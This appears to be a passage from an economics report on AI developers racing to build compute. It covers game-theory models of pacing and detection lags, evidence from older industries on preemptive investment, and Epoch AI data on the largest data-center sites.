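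Trust is the harder requirement. Suppose each firm suspects that the other might never stop, whatever it sees. Two rational firms could still agree to stop on the same date, but each would be tempted to wait for confirmation that the other had stopped. Alternatively, one could stop first, betting that its rival is rational and will soon notice and stop too. Faster detection makes stopping first safer, but it also gives each firm less to lose by waiting for confirmation, which undermines the agreed date.

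There are three zones of trust:

- With low trust, no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, rational firms may stop together at once, or they may never stop.
- With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and the upper limit on that probability falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

Faster detection can move firms from medium trust to low and then to high, even if their beliefs about each other stay the same. In the example, if each firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being rational, stopping together is possible when the average detection lag is longer than 2.3 years (medium trust). When the lag is between about 7 months and 2.3 years, neither firm ever stops (low trust). When it is shorter than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile (high trust).

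This reversal happens only in a narrow band of beliefs, which in the example runs from about a 7% to a 12% chance that the rival is rational. The band is so low because stopping is worth far more than racing in that example. With a hazard of 0.55 and a discount rate of 0.3, stopping and racing are closer in value, and the band runs from about 73% to 82%. Outside the band, faster detection never pushes firms into the zone where nobody stops. The result is a reason to be careful with small improvements in monitoring, but hardly a general argument against transparency.

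### Slowing down with the option to resume

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can choose any speed from zero to one and change it whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, below one. Disaster is possible only when the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. Firms that "pace" move exactly as fast as safety research and so run no risk.

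Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. If two level firms race, the profits of both grow at α − β, and a constant hazard λ threatens to end them. With a discount rate of r, each firm's future profits, per unit of current profit, are worth

1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

If they pace instead, their profits grow more slowly but without risk, and are worth

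1/(r − g(α − β)).

Comparing the two shows that joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With a safety speed of 0.5 and profit parameters of 0.5 and 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2, so the hazard must reach 0.1 a year. That is slightly less than a one-in-ten chance of disaster in each year of racing.

If the hazard is below this level (0.1 in this case), no pair of firms that starts level with safety can sustain joint pacing, because either firm can guarantee itself the value of racing by going ahead alone. Above it, both firms prefer to pace, but they may still race. A firm that slows down alone loses α per unit of progress, instead of the α − β it would lose if both slowed down, because its rival's progress still hurts it. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in this case. Between 0.1 and 0.25,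 the firms can sustain either racing or pacing, and which occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research lowers both limits. If the hazard grows as AI moves further ahead of safety, more patient firms find pacing easier.

In this middle range, a simple threat can keep both firms pacing. If either departs from the plan, both race from then on. No court has to enforce this, but each firm has to notice when the other speeds up, which is difficult when the best models stay inside the company for months before release. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which capabilities stay hidden, and earn nothing, until a fixed lag has passed. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival knows, and it keeps that lead afterward.

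The next table applies the formulas to the same parameters, with a discount rate of 0.3. Joint pacing is worth 5.0 in every row.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Longest hidden lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | Pacing never holds |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | None |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.6 years |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | Any lag |

The lag matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Firms in that position can gain by binding themselves to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Revealing progress does not limit any firm's speed, but it can make a commitment to hold back workable. It does not guarantee restraint, because in the hidden-capability version, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

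Pacing can also come too late, because if AI is already far ahead of safety, the existing systems remain dangerous throughout a long pause. With a hazard of 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, two level firms pause only if safety can catch up within about 1.6 years. If it needs longer, they keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started earlier.

### Why greater danger restrains firms in only some models

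In Tan's basic model, a greater danger doesn't change when firms deploy, but in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, enough danger can stop a race. The models differ mainly in what happens when a firm waits. Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy at the same moment and at the same risk. Waiting can't prevent the disaster, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that slows down may cause its rival to slow down too, or the firm may be the leader, in which case its own pause reduces the danger.

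If a firm in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is level with a rival that will race no matter what, slowing down reduces the firm's profit without changing the frontier. Tan models essentially the same situation. Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a large enough danger makes restraint stable, and attributes the difference to timing, since players in that model choose before the race begins, while Tan's are already racing and assume the rival will accelerate.

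Greater danger leads a firm to hold back when its own restraint can reduce that danger. Whether restraint has this effect depends largely on commitment and information, because a rival responds only to restraint it can see and believe.

Another exception arises in a variant of *Racing to Ruin* where the danger persists after firms stop, and stopping only keeps it from growing. A firm stops when its gain from continuing is no more than the yearly increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard rises by 0.05 a year, and the gain from continuing is 0.2. At a hazard of 0.1, the threshold is 0.25, so the firm stops. At a hazard of 0.4, the threshold is only 0.1, so the firm keeps going because the high hazard already leaves it with little to lose. It therefore matters whether AI risk comes mainly from developing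 new systems or from having powerful ones in use, and there is no agreed answer.

### Disclosure on conditions

Disclosure can harm the firm that discloses. If a developer reveals that it is behind, its rival may relax or may rush to finish first, and details of its systems could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Revelation*, studied parties that can each bind themselves to reveal private information only if the other side has made suitable commitments. They proved that, under certain conditions, these parties can reach an outcome that no alternative would improve for everyone, without a mediator. In some cases this works where unconditional disclosure fails.

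For example, a developer might agree to show a rival its training schedule only if the rival shows its own and is bound not to speed up in response. But DiGiovanni and Clifton were writing about computer programs that can inspect one another's commitments. Companies can't do that, so they would probably need an auditor to hold both schedules and release them together, and a contract or law to enforce the promise not to speed up.

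### How much one firm's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three labs. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the importance of arriving early until racing labs would choose that speed. The useful result is the size of the gap between racing and the common rule, which remains large when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The common rule then cuts that chance to 3.8%.

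Gan measures the incentives by how much cumulative hazard must fall for a lab to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, 0.25 percentage points are enough. A lab acting alone counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it requires 0.75 points. The prize for leading raises the requirement to 8.3 points. Sharing the prize, as Tan suggests, would therefore remove most of the pressure to race in this model.

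One lab's binding promise does much less in this model than in the account by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If only one lab commits to the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut the share of compute they use for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds everyone. A lab that commits first can't count on the others to follow, because rivals in the baseline don't respond to a small act of restraint, and they would speed up if the prize were a smaller part of what labs stand to gain.

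Sharing research works better than restraint by one lab. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan treats this as an ideal because in practice labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Sharing also requires labs to give away their findings, which is far more than telling rivals how fast their own work is progressing.

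### When the thing to be slowed takes years to build

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whatever the labs decide. A lab that cuts the research share of its compute from 50% to 25% delays the end of the period only from 18 to 22.1 months, because it has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. A commitment to limit research therefore loses much of its effect if commitments to build stay in force.

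In *Racing to Ruin*, progress ends as soon as both firms stop. A limit on construction would take longer to work, because sites already being built would continue to open for a year or more after developers stopped ordering data centers. A limit on how developers use their chips could take effect immediately, but a developer could also break it immediately, and rivals might not notice. Breaking a limit on construction would take longer, and cleared ground would give rivals some warning long before the new site could train anything.

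Because of that warning, the cheater's head start is roughly the time its rival takes to notice, plus the rival's construction time, minus the cheater's own. Suppose a developer breaks an agreement by starting a two-year project, and a rival notices after six months. If the rival can also build in two years, it finishes six months after the cheater. If turbines have sold out and it needs two and a half years, it finishes a year after the cheater. The longest workable lag in the pacing example was eight months at a hazard of 0.12, so by a loose comparison the agreement would survive the first case and fail in the second. Reserved equipment could therefore help support a limit on construction, because it lets a developer respond quickly if a rival breaks the agreement, but it would also let that developer cheat quickly.

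Fudenberg and Koh assume in both papers that development has no direct cost. Commitments to build make this assumption more realistic, and it is close to true for a developer bound by take-or-pay contracts. Long contracts might also reduce trust, since a developer that can't cancel years of deliveries may look to its rivals like the type that never stops. A rival that sees only the buildings can't tell whether the chips inside are training models or serving customers.

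## Laboratory experiments and studies of older industries

Because economists cannot observe the same AI developer with and without a binding contract, the closest evidence comes from people and firms that faced a similar choice between investing early and waiting, such as students in a laboratory, hospitals buying scanners and chemical companies adding plants. Most of these studies measure how much rivalry changes the timing of investment, and a commitment to build could undo only part of that change. A study of drive-in movie theaters also estimates what would have happened if every firm had fixed its plans in advance. None of this work tests a commitment to hold back investment.

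### Students competing to invest

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) reports an experiment in which each student watched the value of an investment move on a screen. It started at 50 and rose or fell by 3% five times a second, with slightly better odds of rising. A student who invested received the current value minus a private cost between 50 and 80. Waiting therefore tended to increase the payoff, but at every step there was a small chance that the opportunity would vanish. Students played some rounds alone and others in competing groups of three, where only the first to invest earned anything.

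In theory, a lone student with a cost of 60 should wait to invest until the value reaches 90 or 108, depending on the odds in that session, while a student with two rivals should invest at about 67. In the 2008 working paper, which covers 72 students, the median investment value was 66 or 67 with rivals, against about 80 and 87 for students on their own. The gap was smaller than predicted because the lone students invested too early.

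The odds affected the lone students but made no detectable difference to those with rivals. If developers behave the same way, one in a close race might order chips for delivery in the same year regardless of how it expects chip prices to change. The right investor, the student with the lowest cost, still won roughly 80% of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5% of the time.

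The students became hastier with experience. At first they waited for a profit of 7 or 8 points, but this target fell by about 3 points over the 25 competitive rounds in one version and by about 5 in the other. Given how their rivals actually played, the most profitable fixed target was 7.5. They lost little money by acting too soon, because the expected payoff was small either way.

The students raced even though they learned whether a rival had invested only after the round was over, so secrecy about rivals' moves doesn't prevent a race when second place is worth nothing. A binding promise wouldn't have prevented it either, because if one student had been obliged to invest at exactly 80, the others could have invested at 79 and taken the whole prize. Commitment works in the timing models because the committed firm will still build second and share the market, whereas the second investor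 in the experiment would have received nothing. A commitment to build can therefore ease a race for AI compute only if the developer that comes second still gets something worth having.

Students in the laboratory experiments also paid nothing if they lost. A developer whose rival opens a site first still owes whatever it has promised for its own, so it has more reason than the students did to hesitate before joining the race.

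### Hospitals and MRI scanners

*The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI* (Schmidt-Dengler, 2006) estimates what magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners earned and cost US hospitals, using records of when hospitals adopted them and differences in local demand and competition. It then simulates adoption and splits the effect of competition into business stealing, where hospitals take patients from each other, and preemption, where a hospital tries to adopt before a rival does.

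Competition changed adoption dates and profits substantially, but mostly through business stealing. Preemption accounted for a significant but small share.

Fixing the dates removes only preemption. In the earlier illustration, the second firm still opened three years after the first when dates were fixed. If AI compute resembles MRI, most of competition's effect on opening dates would remain under binding contracts. But the MRI estimate comes from a simulation rather than a comparison of hospitals with and without binding commitments. It is also a share of the total effect, so it can't be converted into months of delay. And hospitals could buy finished scanners, while AI developers have to wait years for a large site.

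### Drive-in theaters with and without fixed plans

*Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (Gil, Houde and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring the effect of commitment itself. It studies the spread of drive-in theaters across 2,713 US counties between 1945 and 1957. Only 15% of the counties gained a drive-in before 1950, but 74% had gained at least one by 1957. Owners had good reasons to wait, because equipment was getting cheaper and the supply of films was improving, but they risked a rival opening first.

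Preemption is hard to detect because a rival that has been deterred never enters the market. Gil and colleagues addressed this problem by using differences in weather between counties to study drive-in theaters. Drive-ins in colder counties had to close for more of the year, so the number of warm days affected revenue but not the cost of opening. Opening early could keep a rival out only in counties with intermediate profitability. In the least profitable counties, a theater owner had little competition to fear, while in the most profitable ones, several theaters would open whatever the first owner did.

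Theater openings fit this pattern. The chance that a county gained a theater before 1950 rose with the share of warm days, peaked where about half the days were warm, then fell. By contrast, the eventual number of theaters kept rising with the share of warm days.

The economists then estimated a model of the industry and simulated each county under two sets of rules. In one, firms see how many theaters are already open before deciding whether to enter. In the other, each firm chooses at the outset how likely it is to enter in each period and keeps to that plan whatever its rivals do. This closely resembles the comparison between Fudenberg and Tirole's flexible firms and Reinganum's committed ones.

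In moderately profitable counties, committing to fixed plans reduced the number of theaters by about 40% at the third of the model's six stages and by 20% at the fifth, with almost no difference by the last. Commitment cut the total cost of entry by about 5%, because firms waited for better terms, and raised the expected value of a firm by about 1%. The main estimate of how much preemption increases early entry fell from as much as 50% in the 2021 working paper to as much as 40% in the published article.

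A 1% gain is small for such a large change in timing. In the invented data-center race with no existing business, flexible plans reduced the two firms' combined value by about a sixth. One likely reason for the difference is that a second drive-in hurt the first less. The model's estimates imply that it cut the first theater's operating profit by a little under 40%, compared with 60% in the data-center example. Some firms also gained from preemption, and their gains offset much of what other firms lost.

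The estimate is weakest in the early period, when commitment matters most. The next table compares the average number of theaters per county in the model with the number that actually opened.

| End of year | Actual | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1949 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1951 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 1953 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| 1957 | 1.78 | 1.81 |

The model predicts too many theater openings in the 1940s and misses much of the surge around 1950, so the 40% is best treated as a rough figure, though not necessarily an overestimate. The weather pattern that indicates preemption is also weaker in the model's early years than in the real openings, which suggests that the model understates preemption.

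The simulation also doesn't separate commitment from a lack of information about rivals. Firms with fixed plans can't respond to the number of theaters already open, so the result would be the same if they had made no promise and couldn't see their rivals. The two situations are quite different for AI compute, where a developer may have a binding contract that everyone knows about, or a flexible plan that nobody else can see. The simulation commits every firm at once, so it can't show what happens when only one developer commits.

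With those caveats, the study supports the prediction that commitments to build will delay early openings when firms would otherwise race. It also suggests that the effect should be largest when nobody knows how many developers the market can support, because the incentive to preempt is strongest then. This is probably true of frontier AI. Developers have little reason to preempt if they expect enough demand for everyone or no serious rival.

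Preemption also occurs in industries other than drive-ins. *The timing and location of entry in growing markets* (Bollinger, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2024) models firms that choose both when and where to open. The threat of preemption makes these firms enter too early and reduces their profits. Data on gas stations, restaurants and hotels in isolated markets are consistent with the model.

### Industries where firms held off

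Competition can also discourage investment. Macher, Miller and Osborne, who studied cement plants' adoption of new kilns, present a model in which competition limits long-run adoption because each firm has too few sales to recover the cost. Having many competitors can still speed up the first adoptions, since each firm wants to adopt before the others. An early rush is therefore poor evidence of how much capacity an industry will eventually have. In the drive-in study, the eventual number of theaters hardly depended on preemption, but those firms were deciding whether to open one theater in one county.

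An established firm may also hesitate because its new product would compete with its old one. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) examines this in the hard disk drive industry between 1981 and 1998, when established manufacturers were slower to innovate than newcomers. The established firms had reason to move early to preempt rivals, but doing so threatened their existing sales. A hyperscaler with a large fleet of older chips is in a similar position to the firms with an existing business in the earlier illustration, for which a commitment to build could bring the first opening forward.

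### Chemical companies taking turns

Chemical companies, like AI developers, add capacity repeatedly, whereas a drive-in owner decided only once whether to enter a county. *Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries* (Gilbert and Lieberman, 1987) examined investment in 24 chemical products. When one firm invested, its rivals temporarily became less likely to expand. Large firms tended to maintain their market shares, while smaller ones tended to invest at the same time as their rivals.

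Gilbert and Lieberman concluded that preemption brought no lasting gain in market share. It mainly reduced the risk that rivals would add redundant capacity at the same time, which helped the industry avoid gluts. If AI developers respond in the same way, a visible commitment to build would stagger new capacity, with one developer going ahead while others wait for the next opportunity. Some developers may not wait, however. The smaller chemical firms tended to expand when their rivals did, perhaps because they were reacting to the same rise in demand or were unwilling to let a rival expand alone.

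In *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, Lieberman (1987) found that established producers of 38 chemicals rarely built excess capacity to keep newcomers out, and that the two groups generally invested in similar ways. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007) also note in *Forward induction and entry deterrence* that there was little empirical support for Dixit's theory that firms use capacity to deter entry. Using spare capacity as a threat might still work when firms try it, but they may avoid it because idle plants are expensive. An AI developer with idle chips would have the same problem.

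Lieberman (1987), in *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, studied 39 products and found that established producers in concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer entered. When another established producer expanded, they reduced their own investment to accommodate it. This difference did not appear in less concentrated industries.

Frontier AI has few producers, so reactions to the same commitment to build might depend on who makes it. Hyperscalers could build less when another hyperscaler commits to a site, but speed up when a new developer signs a large contract. The chemical studies can't establish how strong either reaction would be. They also concern actual investments in plants, which were harder to reverse and easier to observe than most compute contracts.

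### Gas contracts that come before the plant

Contracts for liquefied natural gas are probably the closest industrial parallel to contracts for AI capacity. A liquefaction plant cools gas into a liquid that ships can carry. The plant's owner usually signs long take-or-pay sales contracts before deciding to build. As with a data center lease, the builder can borrow against the income the buyer has promised.

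The order of events doesn't prove that the contracts cause the plants to be built. A project with cheap gas and a good port attracts buyers more easily and is also more likely to go ahead for other reasons, so counting how many signed projects were completed would exaggerate the effect of signing. A more convincing test would compare similar projects where one lost its buyer for reasons unrelated to the project, such as the buyer's bankruptcy.

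Even without such a test, the arrangement shows how a contract could affect timing. A builder that can't borrow without a committed buyer has to wait until one signs before it can get the construction money. The contract brings the opening forward compared with having no buyer, but the need to find one may have delayed the project. A company that can pay for construction itself doesn't face that delay. Take-or-pay contracts should therefore affect opening dates more for developers that rent, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, than for hyperscalers that build with their own money.

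Advance contracts can also move the race to an earlier stage. If buyers in a region need only a limited amount of new gas, the first project to sign them leaves fewer buyers for the next, which may then be postponed. Builders therefore compete to sign buyers first, much as firms in the timing models bid for early reservations. Competition for AI capacity is partly reversed, with buyers competing for space, power and equipment.

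### What may not carry over to AI

AI hardware becomes outdated faster than a cinema screen or a chemical plant. *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics* (2010) models firms that add and remove capacity in large steps. In this model, preemption races are more likely when capacity wears out quickly, firms can recover much of their investment by selling capacity, and their products are close substitutes. The last two conditions can also help firms coordinate.

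Chips lose value quickly, so an order for them gives a developer only a short lead before it has to compete again for the next generation. Land, buildings and grid connections last much longer, so a commitment that secures a powered site could keep its value through several generations of chips. The studies of older industries are therefore a better guide to the race for sites and power than to the race for chips.

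A developer that can easily resell its capacity risks less by ordering early, so a take-or-pay contract with no right of resale may discourage developers from joining the race.

The compute buildout also differs in that suppliers are scarce, so one developer's order can delay another's site. Drive-in owners bought projection and sound equipment in a national market, and the drive-in study contains no evidence that one owner's purchase made another wait. The race for compute could therefore be stronger than the studies of scanners and theaters suggest.

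On the other hand, having few suppliers might restrain the buildout by keeping prices high. *The Welfare Consequences of Free Entry in Vertical Relationships* examines this for MRI scanners in Japan, where hospitals bought too many because each ignored the effect of taking patients from others. Weaker competition among the manufacturers would have reduced the harm. Similarly, expensive chips might prevent some wasteful duplication of data centers. But they might not during a shortage, when high prices may convince buyers to reserve more chips before prices rise again.

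Finally, AI developers often buy capacity from their rivals, as Anthropic does from Amazon and SpaceX. A chemical company that built a plant strengthened its own position, and a rival could respond by ceding market share or expanding. When a developer signs a take-or-pay contract with a competitor, it gains capacity but also gives the competitor money to build more. The supplier also learns how much compute its customer expects to need and when. If the customer fails to pay, the supplier may be able to use the chips for its own models. A commitment to build can therefore strengthen a developer against its other rivals but leave it more exposed to the one that owns the site.

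## The construction record since 2024

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate construction dates for AI developers' sites, and its record now covers more than two years. These dates supplement the evidence from theaters and chemical plants, which is only a rough guide to how AI developers behave. The sites result from commitments to build, and if developers are racing, the order in which they break ground, expand and open sites might show it.

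### The largest sites

Epoch AI keeps a dated page for each site, including *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Meta Hyperion*. The table combines those pages with Epoch AI's latest ranking. IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. H100 equivalents express a site's capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak speed.

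| Site and chip owner | Users | Work began | First chips running | IT power now | H100 equivalents now | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (SpaceX) | Anthropic | April 2024 | August 2024 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 340 MW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | February 2025 | October 2025 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,531 MW in early 2027 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | Anthropic | February 2024 | June 2025 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
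| Abilene (Oracle) | OpenAI | May 2024 | September 2025 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | April 2023 | October 2025 | 636 MW | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | July 2023 | April 2026 | 369 MW | 446,000 | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | Meta | December 2024 | Not yet | 0 | 0 | 1,632 MW in early 2028 |

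The ranking is uncertain. Estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, and the top two sites differ by less than that. In early November, the same ranking had New Carlisle in first place. Epoch AI moved Colossus 2 ahead at the end of the month, when it raised its estimate for that site from 946 to 1,246 MW. Meta says Hyperion will eventually reach 5 GW, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that the Louisiana site alone will reach that capacity.

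Meta saved construction time at its Prometheus site in Ohio, now fourth in the ranking with 676 MW, but still had to wait for power. It put many of the chips in tents and had gas plants built beside them. An infrared drone video from August 31 showed heat rising from four of the six tents in the southern group, while the neighboring plant ran about 69% of its turbine capacity. In the north, twelve more tents looked finished, but Epoch AI judged that they were not yet connected to their power plants.

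The largest site does not necessarily host the largest training run. New Carlisle is part of Amazon's Project Rainier, which has chips in three states. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that most of those chips were running finished models for users in October 2025.

### How fast the record has grown

In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing capacity at one site had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The trend has held since then. At that rate, the largest site would have about 1.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of November, which is almost exactly the current estimate for Colossus 2.

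The record for power has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity would have grown at roughly the same rate if chips had not improved. Better chips therefore explain part of the growth in capacity, but most of it comes from companies building sites that draw more power.

Growth also seems faster than before. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, and Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* put the doubling time for their power at 13 months. An intensifying race would produce such acceleration, but the evidence of acceleration is weak because the recent trend in capacity rests on only ten observations. When Epoch AI varied them within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year,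 a range that includes the older rate of about 2.5-fold.

The order of the record-holders is even less certain than the growth rate. In the June analysis, Prometheus took the lead in February 2026 and again in May, when it reached an estimated 760,000 H100 equivalents. But Epoch AI later estimated only 536,000 for the end of August. In the revised figures, New Carlisle led from December until June 14, when Fairwater Atlanta passed it, and Colossus 2 passed both the next day. Each of these opening dates could be wrong by about three months in either direction, so it is unclear which site was ahead that spring.

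In its June analysis, Epoch AI also predicted a pause, with no site much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. It expected two sites to restore the trend around the end of that year: Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that may belong to Meta. In October, it cut its estimate of the Cedar Rapids site's planned capacity from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100 equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The sites opening in 2027 mostly reflect decisions from 2025 or earlier, so a pause would not mean that developers had stopped competing.

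### What a month is worth

A developer has a reason to hurry even if it has no rivals, because chips that aren't running earn nothing. At a rental price of $2.40 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips bring in

100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40 = $2.1 billion a year,

or about $175 million a month.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses this price to compare ways of powering a site. The paper treats it as a minimum, because a company that couldn't get $2.40 of value from an hour of H100 time should rent the chip to someone who could. For each year before a site opens, the paper multiplies the number of idle chip-hours by the price. It then adds the cost of the power system, discounts everything at 7% a year and divides by the electricity the site will use over its life. This gives a cost per kilowatt-hour that includes the value of the idle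 chip time.

Suppose a site with 100,000 chips, which needs about 131 MW at its peak, could open in two years with its own solar panels and batteries or in five years with a grid connection. The three extra years would cost about $5.0 billion in today's money. Each additional cent per kilowatt-hour costs about $92 million over the life of the site, judging from the study's example in West Texas. Solar power could therefore cost 20 cents more per kilowatt-hour than grid power and still be the better choice, since it would add only about $1.8 billion to the energy bill. On the same figures, opening one month sooner is worth a price increase of about 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for the life of the site.

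The grid is usually the cheapest power source if speed is given no value. Once Newkirk and colleagues include the value of computing lost to delays, a solar and battery system that avoids converting its power to alternating current is the cheapest option in 85% of US locations. That share falls to about 55% if a gas plant can be ready in three years instead of four. In the median location, solar costs less than the grid whenever a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61. These results depend on the assumed waiting times. The study bases its grid delays on power plants seeking a connection, which may wait longer or shorter than data centers do. Some of the equipment in the solar design also isn't yet on the market at this scale.

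The price of $2.40 per chip-hour may be far too low for a frontier developer. Anthropic pays about $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, which has about 220,000 chips, so it pays nearly $8 per chip-hour. Anthropic also uses part of Colossus 2, so the true price is lower if the payment covers some of that capacity.

On the other hand, the study counts the full rent of $175 million a month as lost even if the developer has not bought the chips yet. A developer that can postpone the purchase also postpones the expense. Owning and running a 131 MW site costs about $93 million a month, based on the $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt in Epoch AI's model. A month's delay would then cost the developer around $82 million, the rent minus that expense. A developer that has signed a take-or-pay contract for the chips and the building has to pay anyway, so it loses nearly the whole $175 million. A commitment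 to build can therefore roughly double the cost of opening late, which gives a developer more reason to hurry once it has signed.

### The case that developers are reacting to one another

*The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, a 2024 essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues that the world's only AI company would take its time building, even if it were certain that AI would be as important as the internet. It would wait for revenue, see how well liquid cooling works, put power plants in the right places and avoid committing to several years of spending while chips and models were still changing. On this view, companies build because they are confident in AI, but competition makes them build so quickly.

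The essay describes a cycle in which Amazon and Microsoft each spend more whenever the other does. Scarcity speeds up the cycle, since land or power that one company passes up will go to another. The pressure is greatest on smaller companies, because they may never get a second chance. The largest might overbuild on purpose, since few competitors could survive the write-offs.

This is close to the theory of preemption, but the essay has no dates or figures showing that one company's spending caused another's. Sequoia also has an interest in the outcome because it invests in startups, which, as the essay points out, benefit when cloud companies overbuild and cut their prices.

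Executives keep track of their rank. Converge Digest reported that when xAI's first 100,000 chips came online in 2024, Elon Musk wrote, "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days." According to heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"*, Microsoft said that Fairwater Wisconsin, once complete, would have ten times the computing power of the best-equipped data center then in existence. When the first building opened in April 2026, it had about two-thirds of New Carlisle's capacity. Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's most senior executives in charge of a new organization, Meta Compute, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that Meta did not intend to trail its rivals.

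Boasts like these are also advertising to customers, investors and recruits. None of the three ties a particular order to a rival's action, so they are better evidence that executives want to lead than that a rival's move changed their plans.

The evidence that companies copy one another's methods is somewhat better. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that xAI was building Colossus 2 faster than any competitor was building its own site. The dates in the table support this. Colossus 2 took about eight months from the first work to the first running chips, while Abilene and New Carlisle each took about 16 and Fairwater Atlanta took 30. xAI had a head start because it bought an existing warehouse, but it also generated its own power. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, xAI's was the first major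 data center project to do so and inspired many others. Abilene and Prometheus both have gas turbines on site. But a company facing a five-year wait for a grid connection could have chosen on-site power without xAI's example.

### What else could explain the pattern

Three other conditions would produce a rush of large sites. Demand for AI may be growing for everyone at once, a new generation of chips may make new sites worthwhile for everyone at once, or money may be easy to raise. Each would leave a somewhat different pattern in the dates.

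| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Reaction to rivals | A company starts or enlarges a site soon after a rival's move, even when nothing else has changed |
| Shared demand | Companies start and enlarge sites at about the same time, in no particular order |
| New chips | Sites open together when a chip becomes available, whenever work on them began |
| Cheap capital | Companies start sites when borrowing is easy, especially those that can't pay from income |

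The frequent changes of leader among Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX don't help to decide which of these explanations is right. Companies that each open a few large buildings at a time, on their own schedules, would regularly overtake one another even if none knew the others existed.

The starting dates are more useful, and they suggest that Colossus 1 did not set off the race. Work had begun on four of the six other sites in the table before Colossus 1 ran its first chips. The remaining two are Colossus 2, which belongs to the same company, and Hyperion, where Meta began clearing land about four months after Colossus 1 opened. Meta would have needed to find the land and arrange for power before clearing it, so it may well have decided to build before Colossus 1 opened. The companies could still have been reacting to each other's earlier plans, or to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.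 But a reaction to ChatGPT is hard to separate from a response to shared demand, because every company could see from its success both that OpenAI was ahead and that people wanted the product.

The opening dates fit the chip explanation better. Abilene, Fairwater Atlanta and Colossus 2 all opened between September 26 and October 19, 2025, although their construction start dates spanned almost two years. All three use Nvidia's GB200 chips, and Oracle received its first GB200 racks at Abilene in June 2025. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips and appears to have opened earlier, in June.

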